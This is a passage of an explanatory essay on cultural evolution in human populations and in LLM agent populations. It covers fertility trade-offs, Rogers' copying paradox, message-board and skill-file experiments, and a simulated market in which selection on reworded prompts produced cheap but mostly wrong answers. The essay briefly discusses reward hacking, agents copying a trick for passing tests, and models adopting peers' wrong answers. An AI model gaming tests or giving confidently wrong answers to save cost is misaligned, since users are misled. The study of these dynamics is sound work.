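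The idea is reasonable, because people have faced such trade-offs before. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports evidence of a trade-off between the number of children people had and those children's later success in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland, where the local clergy had to record births and deaths.

In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested whether the investment is beneficial in a modern society. They followed 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find their descendants up to the end of 2009. For each generation they compared school marks, university entry, income, survival, marriage and number of children. The cohort's parents had 3.2 children on average, and the cohort had 1.7.

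Small families brought social success. With class and several other circumstances held constant, children from families with one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more. Their later family income was a fifth of a standard deviation higher, and they were much more likely to enter university. The advantage was greatest in families that already had high status. It faded over the generations but was still visible among the original parents' great-grandchildren. Parents' family size explained 2.0 percent of the variation in education among their children, 1.1 percent among their grandchildren and 0.3 percent among their great-grandchildren.

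Having fewer children did not bring a reproductive advantage in later generations. Goodman and colleagues estimated each cohort member's long-term fitness by calculating how many more children each living descendant could expect to have, weighting that number by genetic relatedness, and adding up the results. Cohort members with more children scored higher across the whole range, with no sign of an optimum at two or three.

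For a parent of two to have as many descendants as a parent of seven, each of the two children would have to leave three and a half times as many descendants as each of the seven. But people who grew up in families with seven or more children scored slightly higher on reproductive success than people from families with one or two, by 0.12 of a standard deviation.

This is strong evidence against a long-run genetic benefit, at least in twentieth-century Sweden. Earlier studies in other rich countries had similar results, but with smaller samples and only one generation of offspring. Pehlivanoglu (2022) cites a conflicting study of Iceland by Lynch, in which large families reduced the fitness and lifespan of the children. A benefit might also come only in some future crisis that wealthy lineages survive and poor ones don't. Colleran reports that modellers who tried to construct such a scenario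 found the conditions for it extremely hard to create.

The Swedish data also fit the prestige account poorly. People born to high-status parents had more children than people born to unskilled workers, largely because many men from poorer families had none. Most of the models assume the reverse, although this finding concerns the status of people's parents, not the status they reached themselves.

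Another version of the investment idea does predict exactly what Goodman and colleagues found, and it doesn't require parents to copy anyone. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argues that evolution gave people a drive to seek wealth and status for themselves and their children, because for most of human history these led to more surviving offspring. In a modern labour market, the same drive leads parents to spend heavily on a few children, and gaining wealth and status no longer leads to more offspring.

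### Groups that kept large families

The Amish, a Christian group in North America who travel by horse and buggy, are an exception to the decline in birth rates. Holmes's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* puts their number in 1900 at only about 5,000. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there are now 421,200, up from about 318,390 in 2017. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of the children join the church as adults.

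Richerson and Boyd regard such groups as support for their theory, because Amish customs limit what members learn from outsiders. A model by Fogarty and colleagues likewise predicts that the spread of norms will not lower fertility where people learn little from their peers. But the economist Robin Hanson complains in Overcoming Bias that Richerson and Boyd show no interest in what happens next. If some groups keep having large families while the rest of the population shrinks, those groups should eventually become the majority.

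They would need a long time. About one person in 20,000 worldwide is Amish. Elizabethtown College says the Amish population doubles about every 20 years, and at that rate it would equal today's world population in a little under 300 years. The latest annual increase, about 10,245 people, implies a doubling time nearer 28 years, at which it would take about 400 years. One year's estimate is weak evidence of a trend, and no group is likely to grow at a steady rate for centuries. Even these rough figures show that selection of this kind works over hundreds of years, whereas the decline took a few generations.

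The outcome depends heavily on how many children stay in the group. With five children per couple, an 85 percent retention rate keeps more than four. If only two of the five stayed, the group would stop growing despite its large families. The children who left would probably have about as many children as their new neighbours.

Colleran describes a model by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) of whether low fertility can last. In the model, large families inevitably take over if children faithfully inherit their parents' preferences about family size. But low fertility can last if children can form different preferences from their parents' and society keeps producing new ways of life that favour small families.

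This would be selection among cultural traits, since Amish parents pass on a way of life. Genetic change is separate and presumably slower. Other studies have found that natural selection now favours people who have their first child earlier, but Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data, so they could not tell whether genes were changing.

### Copying or changed circumstances

Under prediction 1, a habit that lowers reproductive success can spread if people learn it from others as well as from their parents. The fertility decline shows that a habit can spread across most of the world even when it greatly lowers reproductive success. It is much less certain how much of that spread came from copying.

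Some evidence points to copying. Newson and colleagues cite many studies in which people with wider social networks were the first in a population to limit their families. But such people often also have more schooling and different work, which change the cost of having children. Education is especially hard to interpret, because schooling introduces a girl to new ideas and also raises the wages she would give up by leaving work. Colleran reports that studies looking directly at whether contraceptive use spreads through networks had equivocal results.

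Contraception could explain part of the fall in birth rates without any copying of family norms. People may have evolved to want sex and status but not any particular number of children, so fertility fell once they could separate sex from reproduction. Contraceptive technology can't explain all of the fall, because couples in many countries lowered their fertility through withdrawal, which requires no new technology.

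The Amish come closest to a comparison group. They live among people who have fewer children, and Richerson and Boyd stress that the Amish have substantial wealth. But they also differ from their neighbours in religion, work and schooling, so their large families can't show how much family size depends on whom people learn from.

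## When agents choose to learn from one another

Eating the mushrooms that a healthy neighbour eats is safer than trying unknown ones. If copying is easier or safer than finding out for themselves, more people should copy as finding out gets harder or riskier (prediction 2). Rogers' 1988 model shows why a population might still not gain from copying.

### Why copying can leave nobody better off

*Model 18*, an online tutorial on Rogers' model, gives a convenient set of numbers. Everyone starts with a payoff of 1 and earns another 1 for behaviour that suits the current environment. An individual learner pays 0.2 to investigate and finds the right behaviour half the time, for an average payoff of

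1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3

A copier pays nothing and does what a random member of the previous generation did. Each generation, there is a one in ten chance that the environment changes and makes all inherited behaviour wrong. If a share q of the previous generation behaved correctly, a copier's average payoff is

1 + 0.9q

The first copier lives among individual learners, half of whom are right, and gets 1.45. Individual learners get 1.3, so copying spreads. But copiers discover nothing, and as their numbers grow they increasingly copy one another, including behaviour from before the last change. The share who are right, q, falls until copiers also get 1.3. In *Model 18*, this happens when q is one third and 83 percent of the population copies. The average payoff is then the same as it was before anyone copied.

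Only a third of the population is now right, though, down from half when everyone investigated. The copiers avoid the effort of investigating, which makes up for their mistakes.

Rogers measured this mismatch by the correlation between behaviour and environment, which is 1 if everyone always does the right thing. In his version, individual learners never make mistakes. If copying doesn't reduce the benefit and there is a one in ten chance of disturbance, the correlation is 0.89 when investigating reduces the benefit by 20 percent, and 0.56 when it reduces it by 50 percent. The conditions that favour copying therefore also let behaviour move further from what selection would favour. Even a perfect copy can be out of date. Le (2026) also finds this problem in models trained on earlier models' text, in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*

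In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed a remedy in which learners copy first, then investigate if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. With the payoffs above, a population of these critical learners is right 91 percent of the time. Its average payoff is about 1.87, because learners give up some payoff to investigate only when a copy fails. Enquist and colleagues found that the strategy always beats pure copying and usually beats pure individual learning. However, it requires learners to recognise a bad copy. An agent can tell that a command has failed, but it may not notice that a project's working habits are gradually making its results worse.

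### A message board that nobody had to use

In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents communicate under the same conditions as people do. Each run had five copies of one model working at the same time in private workspaces. Each agent had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. Each function took six numbers and returned one, but only three of the six affected the result. For each function, the agent could choose a limited number of inputs and see the true outputs. It then submitted code to predict the outputs for 4,096 new inputs. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always answers zero scores about 0.5.

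Half of the runs had a shared message board. In those runs, the system prompt had one extra sentence introducing the board and naming the tools for reading and posting. It contained no mention of other agents or request for cooperation, and each agent's stated objective was its own average score.

The experimenters first compared 13 models, with ten pairs of runs for each. The five agents in a run all had the same eight functions, and each agent could query each function eight times. By pooling their results, the agents could have had up to 40 observations of each function instead of eight.

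| Model | Score without board | Messages per run | Change in score with board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 8.2 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 7.1 | +0.02 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | 6.9 | +0.01 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.615 | 4.6 | −0.01 |
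| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.502 | 1.1 | +0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.504 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.527 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.443 | 0 | +0.01 |

Only Argon, Sol and Astra gained much. Argon's score rose from 0.629 to 0.943. For a single function, that would mean the mean squared error fell from about 0.59 to about 0.06.

Models that did well alone tended to post more, even though the weakest models had the most to gain, so need was not all that mattered. This is not a good test of prediction 2, because it compares different models, and the prediction is about how one learner responds to different costs. The weaker models may simply have failed to recognize how the board could help them.

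Agents can also post messages without learning from one another. In most Fable runs, the agents found the board empty, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end. Argon's agents planned together. In one run, an agent asked the others to hold their queries, and they waited for its first results before testing complementary inputs. Astra's agents, given identical functions, first shared results after they had used seven of their eight queries. This difference would explain why Argon gained more than Astra from fewer messages, though the evidence is only a few transcripts.

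### Scarce queries and shared tasks

To test the theory more directly, Eichhorn and colleagues gave five of the models 4, 8, 16 or 32 queries per function, and had the agents share none, half or all of their functions. Luna never posted. The other four (Terra, Fable, Sol and Astra) posted more on average when agents had functions in common. The effect was statistically clear for Astra, and for Sol it depended on the query budget.

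Nobody told the agents which functions they shared, so they had to find out from one another. With 16 queries, Sol's agents posted about 3.5 messages per run before they first read a peer's message, whether or not their functions overlapped. After that, they posted 7.7 messages if they shared no functions and 31.8 if they shared all of them. In one run without shared functions, a Sol agent compared its values with a peer's, reported that they did not match and never posted again. These results are good evidence that these agents responded to how relevant the information was, as theories of human social learning predict.

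The effect of query budgets was less consistent. Terra and Fable posted more when they had fewer queries, which fits prediction 2. Sol and Astra posted most with 8 or 16 queries and least with 32. Reading measures copying more closely than posting does, and it showed a similar pattern. When all functions were shared, the proportion of Sol agents that read a peer's message rose from 46 percent with four queries to 80 percent with 16, then fell to 46 percent with 32. Among Fable agents, it fell from 30 percent with four queries to 4 percent with eight, and then to zero.

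The drop at 32 queries fits the theory, since agents with plenty of data need less help. The low figures at four queries are harder to explain. All five agents had the same budget, so when an agent had little data, its peers had little to offer. Eichhorn and colleagues had allowed for this in their hypothesis, which applied only if peers had something useful to share. That condition is reasonable, but it means either a rise or a fall at small budgets could fit the hypothesis. A fairer test would give one agent four queries and its peers 32.

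Dual inheritance theory does not always predict more copying under uncertainty. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* presents a model in which having more options favours copying, but an environment that changes too often works against it.

### A note from an agent that did not exist

In another experiment, Eichhorn and colleagues removed the board and put a text file in a folder that all five agents could write to. In the file, a fictitious "Agent 006" asked others to post their task identifiers and observations. The prompt did not mention the folder or any other agents, but it instructed each agent to explore its whole workspace and read the files there.

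When agents had only four or eight queries per function, Sol and Astra wrote messages in every run, and they wrote more when their functions overlapped. Terra wrote fewer messages, and Fable rarely wrote any. Luna's agents wrote none, although 149 out of 150 came across the request. All the models that wrote messages wrote less with 32 queries. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate.

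So these agents joined an exchange that someone else seemed to have started, rather than starting one themselves. How voluntary their replies were is also debatable, because the file contained a direct request and models are trained to respond to requests.

The experiment does not show divergence. The agents' goal was a high score, and sharing data helped some of them achieve it. Nothing passed from one run to the next, so no habit could build up. The instructions said that query allowances could not be transferred, and some Fable agents thought the request conflicted with their allowance. Others thought it was irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy.

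### Copying a peer's skill file

Agents could read the board without using any of their queries. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), by contrast, agents had to divide a limited budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) between searching, copying and doing the task.

The agents used skill files, which are instructions they read before a task. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise one of its files, test one, leave them alone, or copy the file a peer had just used. It saw the peer's training score along with the file. The tasks were questions whose answers had to satisfy several constraints that a program could check. The experimenters ran six groups of five agents for each of two models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash, and compared them with groups that could not see their peers' files.

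With equal token use, access to peers raised accuracy by 0.14 percentage points for GPT-OSS and 0.98 for GLM, with standard errors of 0.35 and 0.85. Neither difference is statistically significant, though the GLM result is compatible with a gain of two points or with no gain. Copying did help GLM's agents improve sooner, and it reduced the tokens GPT-OSS's agents used while learning by a third, partly because a copied file did not need the full test that every revision required.

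This result resembles Rogers' paradox in that agents copied and their groups did no better for it, but the cause seems to be different. In Rogers' model, copied information goes out of date, and selection raises the share of copiers until copying no longer gives an advantage. Here, nothing adjusted how readily the models copied.

A simpler experiment by Jha and colleagues gives a better idea of what went wrong. Groups of ten agents, built on three smaller models, chose repeatedly among 25 options with fixed but unknown average payoffs. In 93.2 percent of comparable cases, the choice a GPT-OSS-20B agent copied was better than any it had found on its own. Yet GPT-OSS-20B groups that could copy tried far fewer options and earned about half as much per token as those that could not. Groups built on the other two models also earned less per token when they could copy, but those differences were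 not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Some agents also used so many tokens deciding whether and whom to copy that they had none left to act. Qwen3-14B agents completed a choice in 81 percent of rounds when they could watch peers and 98 percent when they could not. The experimenters tried reserving tokens for the choice and, separately, forcing agents to search alone in 15 percent of cases. Each change fixed the problem it targeted, but neither gave the copying groups a reliable advantage. A simple algorithm with no language model did benefit from watching peers in the same environment, so useful information was available.

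Theory predicts that people will also search less when they can rely on others to search. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes the evidence for this as mixed, so it is unclear whether the agents were worse than people in this respect.

Copying also reduced the variety of skill files. Jha and colleagues traced each agent's final file back to the first revision it came from. Groups of five agents that worked alone ended with about five separate lines of descent, while groups that could copy ended with 2.33 on average for GLM and only one for GPT-OSS. But 57 percent of GLM's final files and 83 percent of GPT-OSS's had been revised by one agent, copied by another, and then revised again.

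When the experimenters let each GLM agent copy its peers exactly four times, groups that spread the copying over the whole run finished 2.42 points higher than groups that did it all in the first ten rounds, because copying later gave peers time to produce something worth copying.

### Searching a grid together

He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, compared agents with people more directly. They repeated a 2012 experiment by Mason and Watts in which groups of 16 people spent 15 rounds searching a grid of hidden payoffs. Each participant could see the past choices and payoffs of three neighbours. In the new version, all 16 participants were agents built on gpt-oss-120b.

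He and colleagues counted a choice as copying if it landed within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice. People copied 54 percent of the time and agents 77 percent. People who copied more also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.69 between copying rate and payoff, compared with 0.25 for agents.

A high copying rate is not necessarily a fault. He and colleagues also tested two statistical search programs that estimated the payoffs of untried cells from all the results they could see. These programs chose cells near a neighbour's last choice about 75 percent of the time, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90, and they earned more than the language-model agents. The agents differed from the programs in that their copying had so little to do with how much they earned.

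Some of the choices counted as copying may not have been copied. The agents made 7,677 of their 7,680 first choices at the exact centre of the grid, before they had seen anything from other agents. An agent that then stayed near the centre would count as copying its neighbours. Agents with the same weights can behave alike without copying, like the jukeboxes in Tooby and Cosmides's thought experiment. When the experimenters added one sentence telling agents to start at random, the average payoff rose by 9.44 points and the correlation rose to 0.42, although the copying rate also rose, to 86 percent.

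That is still well below the figure for people, although the people searched different grids and the experiment used only one model. The result suggests that agents can copy less selectively than people, but it does not show that they generally do.

### What careless copying does to a population

Agents follow some of the rules that theorists propose for people. In the clearest case, Sol's agents exchanged far more once they could discover that they shared tasks. Prediction 2 has mixed support, because Terra and Fable posted more when their own data were scarce, while Sol and Astra did so only up to a point.

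Agents copy their peers selectively. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched to it 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for people in an earlier experiment on a different task. The models switched more often on questions they found hard, which fits prediction 2, and about half as often when they reasoned before answering. Arbitrary labels also affected them. They adopted the wrong answer 16.4 percent of the time when the experimenters had assigned them and their peers to the same colour group, and 4.2 percent when the peers were in the other group.

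Copying that ignores quality does not by itself push behaviour in any direction. If agents adopt each habit in proportion to how often they see it, then on average as many agents drop a harmful habit as adopt it, and β in the simplified model is zero. The habit can still become common by chance, or because it was there first. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reports roughly this kind of copying on a wiki that OpenAI's agents had turned into a message board.

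Careless copying can also spread one agent's mistake to the whole group. Suppose one of five agents writes a harmful habit into its skill file, and the habit doesn't affect the scores the agents see. If all the agents' skill files eventually descend from just one of the original five, there is about a one in five chance that every agent ends up with the habit. If the agents had worked alone, only one of them would have it.

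Checking copied habits before using them, as Enquist and colleagues propose, would catch those that lower the score an agent can see, but not those that raise it in a way nobody intended. For example, an agent that copies a trick for passing tests and checks it by running the tests will find that the trick works.

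## Inherited prompts in a simulated market

In most experiments so far, agents stayed in the population even when their habits did badly. A company that pays for its agents would presumably drop the ones that lose money and base new ones on those that make money. Habits could then spread or disappear without any agent deciding to copy anything. Researchers disagree about how far this will happen to real-world AI systems, but an experimenter can make it happen in a simulation.

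Charlie Pilgrim and three colleagues studied inherited prompts in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, published in October 2026. They ran a neutral condition to check for chance drift and copying bias.

### How the market works

Each run had 20 agents, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they had identical weights and differed only in their system prompts. The experimenters wrote one short prompt, which told the agent that it worked for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit its answer with a particular tool. They then had the same model reword this prompt once for each founding agent. They allowed it to add or remove sentences and constraints, or to change the framing, but gave no hint of what would count as an improvement.

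A run lasted 25 rounds. In each round every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market charged only for wrong answers, at 500 units each, and the other charged only for the tokens an agent wrote, at one unit each.

An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the program randomly picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had the model reword that agent's prompt for the newcomer. Inheritance is purely vertical, since each newcomer has one parent and keeps its prompt for life.

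The agents had no information about the payment rule or the threat of bankruptcy, got no feedback, and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that reworded the prompts had no information about the market either. So no agent could plan how to make a profit or learn from its losses.

To break even, an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time in the first market and use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. The founders were right 37 percent of the time and used about 310 tokens per answer, so an average founder would have gone bankrupt in its fifth round in either market.

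The neutral condition had no money. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen agents. The experimenters ran each of the three conditions ten times, using the same ten sets of problems.

### What each rule produced

| | Fined for errors | Charged per token | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
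| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Replacements per run before the last round | 18.6 | 48.5 | 48 |
| Founders with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final agents descended from the leading founder | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The market that fined agents for errors produced accurate agents, and the one that charged for tokens produced brief ones. The brief agents were also wrong nine times out of ten, even though their market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy.

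By the last rounds of the token-charged runs, the prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In the other market, prompts told the agent to work step by step and double-check its calculations. The rewording model had no information about which market it was writing these lines for, and the market determined which of them survived.

### What happens without selection

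Selection alone does not explain the rise in accuracy from 37 to 94 percent, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral runs, where nothing favoured accurate agents.

This rise was not statistically significant. Its p-value was 0.039, below the usual 0.05 threshold for a single test, but Pilgrim and colleagues ran twelve tests, and correcting for that raised it to 0.117. They do not rule out that rewording has a bias of its own, and there is some reason to think it does. Under chance drift, accuracy should rise in some runs and fall in others (prediction 3). The test statistic they report implies that it fell in at most two of the ten neutral runs, which looks more like copying bias. Perhaps rewording tends to make a prompt more elaborate, and an elaborate prompt leads the agent to write out more of its working.

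In the market that fined errors, final accuracy was 94 percent, significantly higher than the neutral runs' 67 percent. This 27-point difference is a little less than half of the total rise, but it probably understates the effect of selection, because the neutral runs had more than twice as many replacements and so gave copying bias more chances to act. It is less certain that selection increased token use in this market, because 443 tokens is not significantly more than the neutral runs' 383.

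The collapse in the token-charged market is the most reliable result. If rewording tends to make answers longer and more accurate, selection had to overcome that tendency, and the token-charged runs still ended 57 points below the neutral ones.

*Cultural selection drives the evolution of human communication systems* tests for selection against a null hypothesis of chance drift. Studies of language models need a stricter baseline that also allows for copying bias.

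Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured this bias directly. They had a model alter a small program 300 times in succession and accepted every valid alteration, so there was no selection. In 87 percent of 150 chains, the program took fewer than 20 different structural forms. A conventional method that swaps in random pieces of code produced about 143. The wording of the request had a large effect. The model averaged 140 forms when asked for "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 when asked for a program with "a small mutation applied".

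A neutral condition therefore has to use the same model and rewording instruction as the conditions it is compared with. Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition meets that requirement.

### Counting the surviving families

Every agent in the market descends from one of the 20 founders, which gives a second way to detect selection. Some founders' families die out even when replacement is random, and one can calculate how many should be left.

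The calculation works backwards from the final population. Suppose its members trace back to k different agents at some earlier moment. One replacement further back, two of those lines meet if the newest agent is one of the k, which has a probability of k/20, and its parent is one of the others, which has a probability of (k − 1)/19. *Recent progress in coalescent theory* (2009) derives this merging rule for the Moran model, in which individuals die and are replaced one at a time. The probability that a given replacement merges two lines is

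k(k − 1)/(20 × 19)

and the average number of random replacements needed to get from 20 lines down to k is

380 × (1/k − 1/20)

This gives 44 replacements to reach six lines and 57 to reach five. So after about 50 random replacements, roughly six founders should still have descendants. Pilgrim and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it fits their neutral runs, which kept 6.7. (Those runs replaced agents two at a time, which makes little difference.)

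The token-charged runs had almost the same number of replacements but kept an average of only 1.3 founder lineages. In eight of the ten runs, every final agent descended from a single founder. If chance alone decided which lineages survived, reaching that point would take 361 replacements on average. Chance drift therefore cannot account for the gap, and some founders' prompts must have been much better than others at surviving and getting copied.

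Selection was stronger in the runs with fines for errors than a direct comparison with the neutral figure of 6.7 founding lines suggests. These runs kept 5.1 lines after only about 19 replacements, when chance alone should have left ten.

We can't tell from the number of families which trait made some of them succeed. Families would also disappear quickly if a few agents earned more through luck, since only the top five could become parents. But luck would not have changed behaviour in the same direction each time, and token use fell in all ten token-charged runs.

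### Why accuracy fell with token use

Biologists call two traits correlated when a shared mechanism makes them evolve together, so selection on one also changes the other.

Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Squaring it gives 0.67, so about two thirds of the variation in accuracy went along with variation in token use. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral runs, at 0.78, so it came from the model and not from either market.

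The mechanism is fairly well understood. The experimenters had switched off the model's separate thinking mode, so agents could reason only in the text they wrote, which cost them money. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without written reasoning, most models can multiply three-digit numbers more than 90 percent of the time, but even frontier models cannot multiply five-digit numbers. Each problem in the market included two five-digit multiplications.

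Better wording would probably not have avoided the trade-off. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compared many ways of asking a model to be brief, including limits on words, reasoning steps and Chinese characters. Almost all fell on the same curve relating length to accuracy.

Dairy farming has a well-documented case of the same thing. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard et al., 2019) reports that selective breeding helped raise the average cow's yearly milk from 6,309 kilograms in 1964 to 11,324 in 2004. Over the same period, the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. Breeders did not want this, and there was no genetic evaluation of pregnancy rates until 2003. The University of Minnesota had kept a line of unselected Holsteins under the same conditions as a selected line, which provided a control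 like the neutral runs. Neither milk yield nor fertility changed in the unselected cows, so feed and management could not explain the decline in fertility.

Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they knew that accuracy and token use were linked. Their experiment therefore shows that selection on a priced trait can ruin an unpriced one, but not how common such links are elsewhere. They tested one model on one kind of task, and chose the rewording instruction, population size and number of rounds partly from a pilot.

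The pressure is common, since most real systems charge for tokens or limit them. Customers who check answers would soon stop paying for wrong ones. The risk is greater when answers can't be checked or nobody checks them.

### Ten generations of a giving game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran their experiment without a neutral condition. Groups of 12 agents played a game in which one agent gives some of its resources to another, who receives double the amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping what it has. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again. The experiment ran for ten generations.

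The outcome depended on the model. In each model's best run, the share that agents gave away rose by an average of 4.35 percent per generation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell by 1.65 percent with GPT-4o. Cooperation took hold in only three of Claude's five runs, those in which first-generation agents gave away at least half of their resources on average. It failed in the other two, where they gave away 44 and 47 percent.

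Selection may have caused the rise, if generous agents did well because others rewarded them. But Claude may also write a more generous strategy whenever it revises one. Suppose, for illustration, that the agents of one generation give 50 percent on average, and the survivors among them give 52. In the next generation, half of the agents are survivors who still give 52, and half are newcomers who give 56, so the average rises to 54. Selection accounts for two points of that rise, because the survivors were two points more generous than their generation's average. Rewriting accounts for the other two, because half of the group is now four points more generous than the survivors. The average would also have risen to 54 if the survivors had given 50 and the newcomers 58, but selection would have contributed nothing.

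Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors, and GPT-4o's newcomers less so. This is consistent with copying bias in opposite directions but does not establish it. Under many strategies, an agent gives more to generous partners, so a newcomer's generosity depends partly on the agents it joins. They suggest comparing newcomers' strategies against a fixed set of other players.

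Their agents also knew that the goal was to finish with as much as possible and that the better half would survive. Newcomers saw the survivors' scores too. They could therefore have worked out a better strategy for themselves, which would be guided variation. In a neutral condition, survivors would be chosen at random and nothing else would change. If giving still rose just as fast, selection would not be needed to explain the increase.

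Removing social learning altogether is not a substitute for this. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had agents fish from a shared stock that collapsed if they took too much. Groups lasted 16.2 rounds on average when agents could neither learn from higher earners nor vote on a common rule, 17.6 with only the learning, and 27.1 with only the vote. Agents in the first arm saw nothing of their peers, so the small difference between 16.2 and 17.6 combines the effect of seeing other agents at all with the effect of favouring the successful ones. A neutral arm would have shown agents randomly chosen peers, but not what those peers earned.

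### Divergence from what?

Users asked the token-charged agents for the value of an expression, but by the end nine in ten answers were wrong. This departure from the task persisted because new agents inherited the prompts that caused it.

No agent had to disobey its instructions for this to happen. An agent that is forbidden by its system prompt to show its working, and then guesses, is following its instructions. The instructions themselves drifted from their original purpose over several rewordings.

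It is less clear that the agents departed from their training objective. Training probably rewarded Claude Sonnet 4.6 both for correct arithmetic and for following system prompts, and an agent told to work out five-digit problems silently cannot do both. The experiment did not measure how training would have scored such an agent's answers.

The market's designer paid agents for any answer and charged them for length, and so got cheap answers. A real business that charged its agents for tokens would want answers to be right as well as cheap. Pilgrim and colleagues note a resemblance to reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the job the reward was meant to encourage. However, the agents in their market did not know there was a reward.

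The market that charged for tokens acted like a reviewer with the wrong criterion in the earlier model of notes under review. It removed the agents that showed their working and kept the ones that guessed, so selection spread the harmful habit. When the market fined errors, the same process of bankruptcy and rewording produced agents that kept closer to their task than their founders had.

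## Ideas passed along a chain of agents through memory files

In the simulated market, agents became more accurate even in runs where replacement was random, probably because prompts were reworded. Some theorists think that changes like these, made during copying, explain much of human culture. They would expect an idea to move towards the form its learners most readily produce, which is prediction 4.

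### Rebuilding instead of copying

If a lecturer misspells a word on the board, most students will write it correctly in their notes. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, use this example to show that learners often rebuild what they learn instead of copying it. When many learners change an idea in the same direction, different versions of it end up alike. Sperber calls this process "cultural attraction", and he calls the forms that the versions approach "cultural attractors".

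The pull can come from the mind or from the surroundings. Children hear "red" used for many shades, but human colour vision makes one of them stand out, so people agree on what a typical red looks like. Colour vision doesn't make one shade of indigo stand out, so the meaning of "indigo" may stay stable only where people can point to indigo-dyed cloth.

Claidière and colleagues show how attraction differs from selection with a made-up population that borrows the Latin word "data". Some people say "dar-ta", and others say "day-ta", which fits English better. Each utterance of either form leads to five later utterances of the same form. But each "dar-ta" also leads to four of "day-ta", while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 of "dar-ta". If r is the number of "dar-tas" for each "day-ta", then one step later it is

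r′ = (5r + 0.1)/(4r + 5)

This stops changing when 4r² = 0.1, at about 14 percent "dar-ta" and 86 percent "day-ta". The starting mix doesn't appear in the result, so the population ends up there whether it begins with nearly all of one form or nearly all of the other. "Day-ta" ends up more common because people who hear "dar-ta" often say "day-ta", even though neither form is better at reproducing itself.

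Boyd and Richerson's models mostly assume that people choose among ideas and copy them fairly faithfully. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) compares baby names with the story of Cinderella. Parents pick a name from those in use and copy it exactly, so a name's success depends on how many parents choose it. People don't retell Cinderella word for word, but the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother recur, perhaps because they are easy to remember.

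Selection stops once everyone has the same version of an idea, but rebuilding can still change it. Boyd and Richerson had already modelled both processes, as content bias and guided variation, so Acerbi and Mesoudi think the two camps differ mainly in emphasis and that most real cases fall between the examples of names and Cinderella. Morin (2016) replies in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* that the difference matters because people learn mainly through argument, communication and selective trust, which may not have evolved to copy anything faithfully.

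The answer can also depend on the level of detail one considers. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) gives the example of a listener who hears a story with parts ABCDEF and retells it as ADE. The story as a whole has changed, but one could equally say that three of its parts survived selection.

In *What are cultural attractors?*, Buskell (2017) found that theorists use the term in four different ways. Here it means a copying bias that leads to the same form from different starting points.

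### The telephone game

In the game of telephone, each player whispers a message to the next. Psychologists have used variants of it since the 1930s to study how people change what they pass on. The game serves as a neutral condition because there is only one text at each step. With no rival versions to select from, any consistent change must come from the retelling.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with six language models. The researchers passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 agents, with five chains for each text. The agents had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Programs scored every version for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

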